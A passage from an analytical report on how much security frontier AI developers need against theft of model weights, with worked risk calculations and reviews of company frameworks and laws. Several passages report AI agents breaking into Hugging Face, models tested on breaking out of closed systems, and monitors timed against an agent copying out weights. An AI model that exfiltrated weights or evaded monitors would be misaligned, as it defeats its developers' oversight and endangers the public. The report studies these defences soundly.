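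Koessler and colleagues would also leave the choice of limit to regulators, because people outside the companies bear much of the harm. But the experts in the survey preferred that neither companies nor governments decide alone. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) found that no major jurisdiction had publicly set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

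*Safety Co-Option* argues that talk of an AI arms race has taken the place of any public decision about acceptable risk and has lowered safety standards. But the race is also a reason for stricter weight security, since a stolen model helps the rival that the country is trying to beat.

### When the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten

The theft rates in the example could easily be ten times too high or too low, and the table shows how that would change each rule's result. The 1% and 10% limits follow from accepting one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

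| True rates | Thefts a year at SL3 and SL4 | SL4 pays if a theft costs more than | Level needed for a 1% limit | Level needed for a 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 0.014 and 0.0036 | $48 billion | SL4 | SL3 |
| As estimated | 0.14 and 0.036 | $4.8 billion | Above SL4 | SL4 |
| Ten times higher | 1.4 and 0.36 | $0.48 billion | Above SL4 | Above SL4 |

With the 10% limit, the answer ranges from "SL3 is enough" to "SL4 is not enough". The attacker rule isn't in the table because it would give the same answer in every row.

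The public record makes the bottom row unlikely for the past few years. At 1.4 thefts per developer-year, there would have been about 27 thefts in 19 developer-years. If the public hears of 30% of thefts, the chance of hearing of none would be about 1 in 3,000. The record fits the top row very well, but it can't rule out rates as high as the bottom row's in the future.

A developer doesn't need to be sure which row is right before it acts. Suppose a theft would do $20 billion of damage, counting harm to everyone, and the true rates are either as estimated or ten times lower. The upgrade prevents about $2.1 billion of expected loss a year if the estimates are right, and $0.2 billion if the rates are ten times lower. It is worth its $500 million cost if there is at least a 16% chance that the higher rates are right. A developer can therefore sensibly pay for SL4 even if it believes the upgrade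 will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

Cost-benefit analysis should use the average over all plausible rates, which already accounts for the high ones. The choice of figure matters more when a regulator is comparing it with a limit on catastrophes. Suppose the rate at SL4 has a central estimate of 3.6% and a 90% range from 0.36% to 36%, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The average is then 9.6%, which only just meets a limit of 10%. But there is a 23% chance that the true rate exceeds the limit, and the upper end of the range is far above it.

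Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. This favours the upper end of the estimated rate for weights that could contribute to a catastrophe. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, but a developer that has been too careful can relax its rules later. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice also expects a margin, to allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss something, and protections that fail.

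Acting on an upper bound makes less sense when the bound is high only because there is little data. By the rule of three, a new developer that has gone one year without a theft has an upper bound of three thefts a year. A regulator that acted on that figure would demand the strictest security from the newest company, even if its model wasn't worth stealing. The upper bound should also reflect evidence about attackers, defences and comparable organisations.

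### Starting before the capability arrives

The higher security levels take years to build, but all these calculations assume a developer can adopt SL4 immediately. Ladish understood from RAND's work that some of the research needed for SL5 might take as long as five years, though he said he didn't know whether that was right. A developer that expects a dangerous ability in three years can wait a year before starting on SL4 if SL4 takes two years to build, but if SL5 takes five years, it would have had to start on SL5 two years ago to have it in time.

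The developer therefore needs an earlier trigger for starting work, as well as the capability threshold at which the protection has to be ready. Suppose a model's score on a test of dangerous skills doubles every six months. If a security level takes two years to build, work has to start when the score is a sixteenth of the dangerous score. If it takes five years, work has to start at about a thousandth of the dangerous score, which is probably too low for the test to measure, so a date or a forecast is a better trigger than a test result.

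The deadline also comes before the model's public release. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their newest systems internally first. A thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist, so the protection should be ready before training produces a model with the dangerous ability. Caputo and colleagues propose that companies classify a model's risk before training begins, using forecasts of its abilities, and repeat the classification up to and after release.

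Forecasts can be wrong in either direction, so the developer has to decide which mistake is worse. If a theft would cost $20 billion in total, having SL4 ready two years early wastes $1 billion, while having it ready two years late adds about $4.2 billion of expected loss. A developer with these numbers should plan for the ability to arrive earlier than the most likely date.

Attackers may also become more active while the developer is upgrading its security. If state campaigns double every year from the present rate of one every two years, the developer has a 32% chance of losing its weights during the two years it spends at SL3. By the time it reaches SL4, it faces two campaigns a year, and its theft rate is 11% instead of 3.6%. That exceeds the 10% limit, which SL4 would have met when the upgrade began, so the developer should compare the limit with the theft rate it expects on completion.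 If it can't reach a level that meets the limit in time, it has to delay the model or accept a higher risk than it said it would.

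## Thresholds that companies and laws now use

AI companies and governments have mostly adopted capability thresholds, often combined with a named type of attacker. No published rule appears to limit how often thefts may happen, so none depends on an estimated breach rate. The rules differ widely in which attackers they cover and how easily a company can excuse itself from complying.

### Anthropic

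Anthropic based its first policy, from September 2023, on what its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments. If a model's abilities passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASL). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to need it.

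Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood that month, ASL-3 security had to stop criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and untargeted state hacking. It did not have to stop state programmes aimed at Anthropic, because the company reasoned that a model requiring ASL-3 security would add little to what those states could already do. A revision on 14 May 2025 also excluded sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from the requirement (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

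In the invented example used earlier, the excluded attackers would account for between 71% and 93% of the thefts expected at SL3, depending on how many insiders are sophisticated. Targeted state campaigns cause 0.10 of the 0.14 thefts expected each year, and insiders cause 0.03. A developer could meet the standard and still carry nearly all of the risk from the excluded attackers. Leaving states out makes sense if the aim is to keep amateurs from getting help with a biological weapon, but much less sense if the aim is to keep a rival state from catching up.

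In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the controls it planned for ASL-3. Nobody would have standing access to the weights. Staff would get temporary access after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned regular sweeps for listening devices, which look more sensible since OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room. The list also included bait, such as fake model weights that raise an alarm when somebody accesses them. Bait raises the chance of noticing a theft, which few other security measures do. If a thief can't tell the real file from three fakes, there is a 75% chance that the first one they open sets off the alarm.

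Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3 in February 2026 and had amended that version three times by the end of May. The company now publishes safety goals and regular Risk Reports, which it says quantify the risk from all its deployed models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, still uses phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" in its main claims about misaligned models. Since April, the trust that oversees the company has been able to request an outside review of these reports.

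In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new policy as keeping ASL-3 protection for all of Anthropic's models and bringing insiders back into scope. Anthropic's separate recommendations for the whole industry go further, naming RAND's SL4 and covering insiders up to and including the chief executive. But thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time.

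Anthropic's largest recent security effort was not triggered by a published threshold. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training (the first stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that one purpose was to improve the safeguards around its weights. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to a model's release, but Mathur and the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, both say the delay applies to pre-training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

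He also said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret because it depends on how hard the company looked and what it counts as an issue. About 18 of the issues would have offered a step towards the weights if the rate were one in 1,000, but probably none would have if it were one in 100,000. A more useful measure for outsiders is whether hired attackers now fail more often than before the repairs.

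### Google

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) ties each dangerous ability to a security level based on RAND's scale. Google added Level 2+, which combines RAND's SL2 with measures such as a dedicated insider-risk team and simulated attacks to protect against insiders and well-funded non-state groups.

| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
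|---|---|---|
| Help people of low to medium means cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people who would gain most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Greatly assist high-impact cyber attacks | 2+ | States may want the model, but defenders can adapt, and stronger security would slow innovation |
| Change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale (exploratory) | 2+ | The harm would come slowly, and society can defend itself |
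| Substantially speed up AI development | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, but the speed-up needs more than the weights |
| Fully automate any team of Google's AI researchers at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater abilities |

Google chooses a security level by weighing the harm from a theft against the harm to innovation, but it gives no figures for either.

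The reasoning about weapons also assumes that whoever steals the weights keeps them from spreading. In the earlier invented example, a theft by a state had a 0.1% chance of leading to catastrophe and a theft by anyone else had a 2% chance, so states caused 11% of the catastrophes. If one in ten state thefts ended with the copy leaking to criminals, and those thefts carried the 2% risk, the states' share would rise to 27%. A state's stolen copy could leak much as Mistral's model did, through one careless or disloyal person.

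Google may also judge a model's security adequate without the recommended level if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. If several developers relied on matching their rivals, the least careful of them would set the standard for all. Google recommends Level 4 with the caveat that the whole field has to adopt it, and says its recommendations will do little good otherwise. The critique *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes Level 2+ but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement.

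Google does use something like a base rate elsewhere in the same document. When it decides whether a released model's safeguards are good enough, it considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. It doesn't list that factor for the security of the weights, perhaps because there is so little history.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology or chemistry triggered security controls, but OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical.

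OpenAI had to develop that response when it may already have had such a model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls, including better protection and encryption of the weights. Eleven days later, many of those jobs were still waiting to move to safer systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would have avoided much of the delay if it had set an earlier trigger for building those systems.

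Most of the new controls treat the model as the attacker, which is understandable after AI agents broke into Hugging Face. By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The lack of access also hinders human thieves who break in over the network. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the closed systems. If it published the number of attempts and escapes, outsiders could calculate a failure rate, as they can for mock attacks at nuclear plants.

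OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent sending out weights at 100 megabits per second could copy about 45 gigabytes in that hour, less than a twentieth of a terabyte. A response that took the full hour could therefore still stop such a theft, if the monitors detected it and the connection was no faster. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

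OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, sets out how the company meets its legal duties. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control, but it gives no figures and sets no limit. It protects weights through encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. OpenAI lists the same measures for every tier of model ability and doesn't specify how strong an attacker they should defeat.

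### Meta, xAI and the twelve frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve company policies, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework. The 2025 version of Meta's framework limited access to a high-risk model to a core research team and called for protection against hacking, but it did not specify how capable an attacker the protection should stop. xAI's risk framework, published in August 2025, aimed to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

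In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI graded twelve company frameworks against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved by copying practices their peers already used.

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The researchers wanted companies to pair each threshold for a model's ability with a threshold for how well the protections work, and to argue why meeting the protection threshold keeps the risk tolerable. Even Anthropic, which ranked first, had no quantitative threshold for its containment measures.

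The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which the researchers took from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and from earlier work that one of them led. They graded what the companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks, though not always to make their promises stricter. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

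### What the law requires

The European Union's rules are the most useful for counting thefts. Developers of the most capable models can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Under the final Code, from July 2025, each signatory must name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that are not states. Signatories must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. These reports go to the AI Office and not to the public.

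California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the SaferAI researchers point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can therefore make compliance easier by promising less.

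California's law requires developers to report a theft of weights only if physical or catastrophic harm follows. In the invented example, five developers at SL3 would together have 0.7 thefts of weights a year. If one theft in 100 led to such harm, the state would receive a report of a theft about once in 143 years. The law also exempts safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED that it is strong and was meant to be one that Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed his earlier bill, would sign.

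New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. An Illinois law requires audits from 2028. Audits could show whether a company does what its framework promises, but they can't show whether its theft rate is acceptable because no limit has been set.

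The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and has less force than any of these laws. According to the Associated Press, six technology companies agreed with President Trump to "self-police" through internal controls and an outside auditor.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that Congress go further. Companies would have to assess security risks before training a new frontier model, as Mathur reports, and regulators could block the training if they found the risk unacceptable. This would close a gap in rules that apply only at release, but regulators would still have to define "unacceptable".

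### The senators' questions

Senators Banks and Grassley wrote on 29 April 2026 to the five American developers counted earlier, and to Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published with *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), sets a deadline of 26 May for written answers, six days later than the date Axios reported.

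Answers to several of the nine questions would supply information that outsiders now have to guess. The senators asked how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights and how that number has changed. In the invented example, the number was 3,000. If it were 150 at some company, expected insider thefts there would fall from 0.03 to 0.0015 a year at the same rate per person. The senators also asked how many of those people are Chinese nationals and which roles are closed to them. Nationality would be a crude guide to insider risk, because most of the American spies discussed earlier were citizens with security clearances.

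In two questions about disclosure, the senators asked each company for its policy on notifying the government if it suspects that a foreign-linked person has taken weights, and if one of its own models tries to take them. A company with no policy had to say so and explain why. The answers would help distinguish undetected thefts from those a company detected but kept private.

The most direct question was whether each company believes it can "robustly secure" its weights against Chinese attackers. A yes would mean little, because the senators didn't specify an operational capacity or a time period. One company could have in mind an ordinary criminal gang in China, and another a top-priority state operation lasting two years. None of the nine appears to have published its answers.

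### The case for and against leaving out the rate

Thresholds that don't use rates have the same advantages as the attacker rule. Inspectors can check them, and a company can't avoid them by pointing to a clean record. They can also be applied quickly. OpenAI announced its new restrictions on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. A study of how often states attack OpenAI could have taken months and still left a wide range of possible rates.

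Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set chance of disaster, because developers' choices change the odds. Their choices also change the odds of theft. This is a good objection to applying one industry-wide rate to every company, but a weaker one to an estimate for a particular security level, which is meant to show how much those choices matter.

These rules don't show whether the required level of security is enough. Suppose that a state would steal the weights of a developer at Google's Level 2+ once every four years, and that society will accept one catastrophe per developer in 10,000 years. Level 2+ is adequate only if at most one theft in 2,500 leads to catastrophe. If the weights would be stolen once every 40 years, one theft in 250 would be tolerable. Google may have good grounds for believing one of these pairs of estimates, but nobody outside the company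 can tell which one it believes or dispute it.

SaferAI researchers point out that a company that doesn't state a tolerance still sets one through the protections it chooses. Next to each security level, the company could publish how many serious attacks it expects each year, what share it thinks would succeed, and how often its own test attackers got through. This would open its choice to challenge without turning a shaky estimate into a binding limit.
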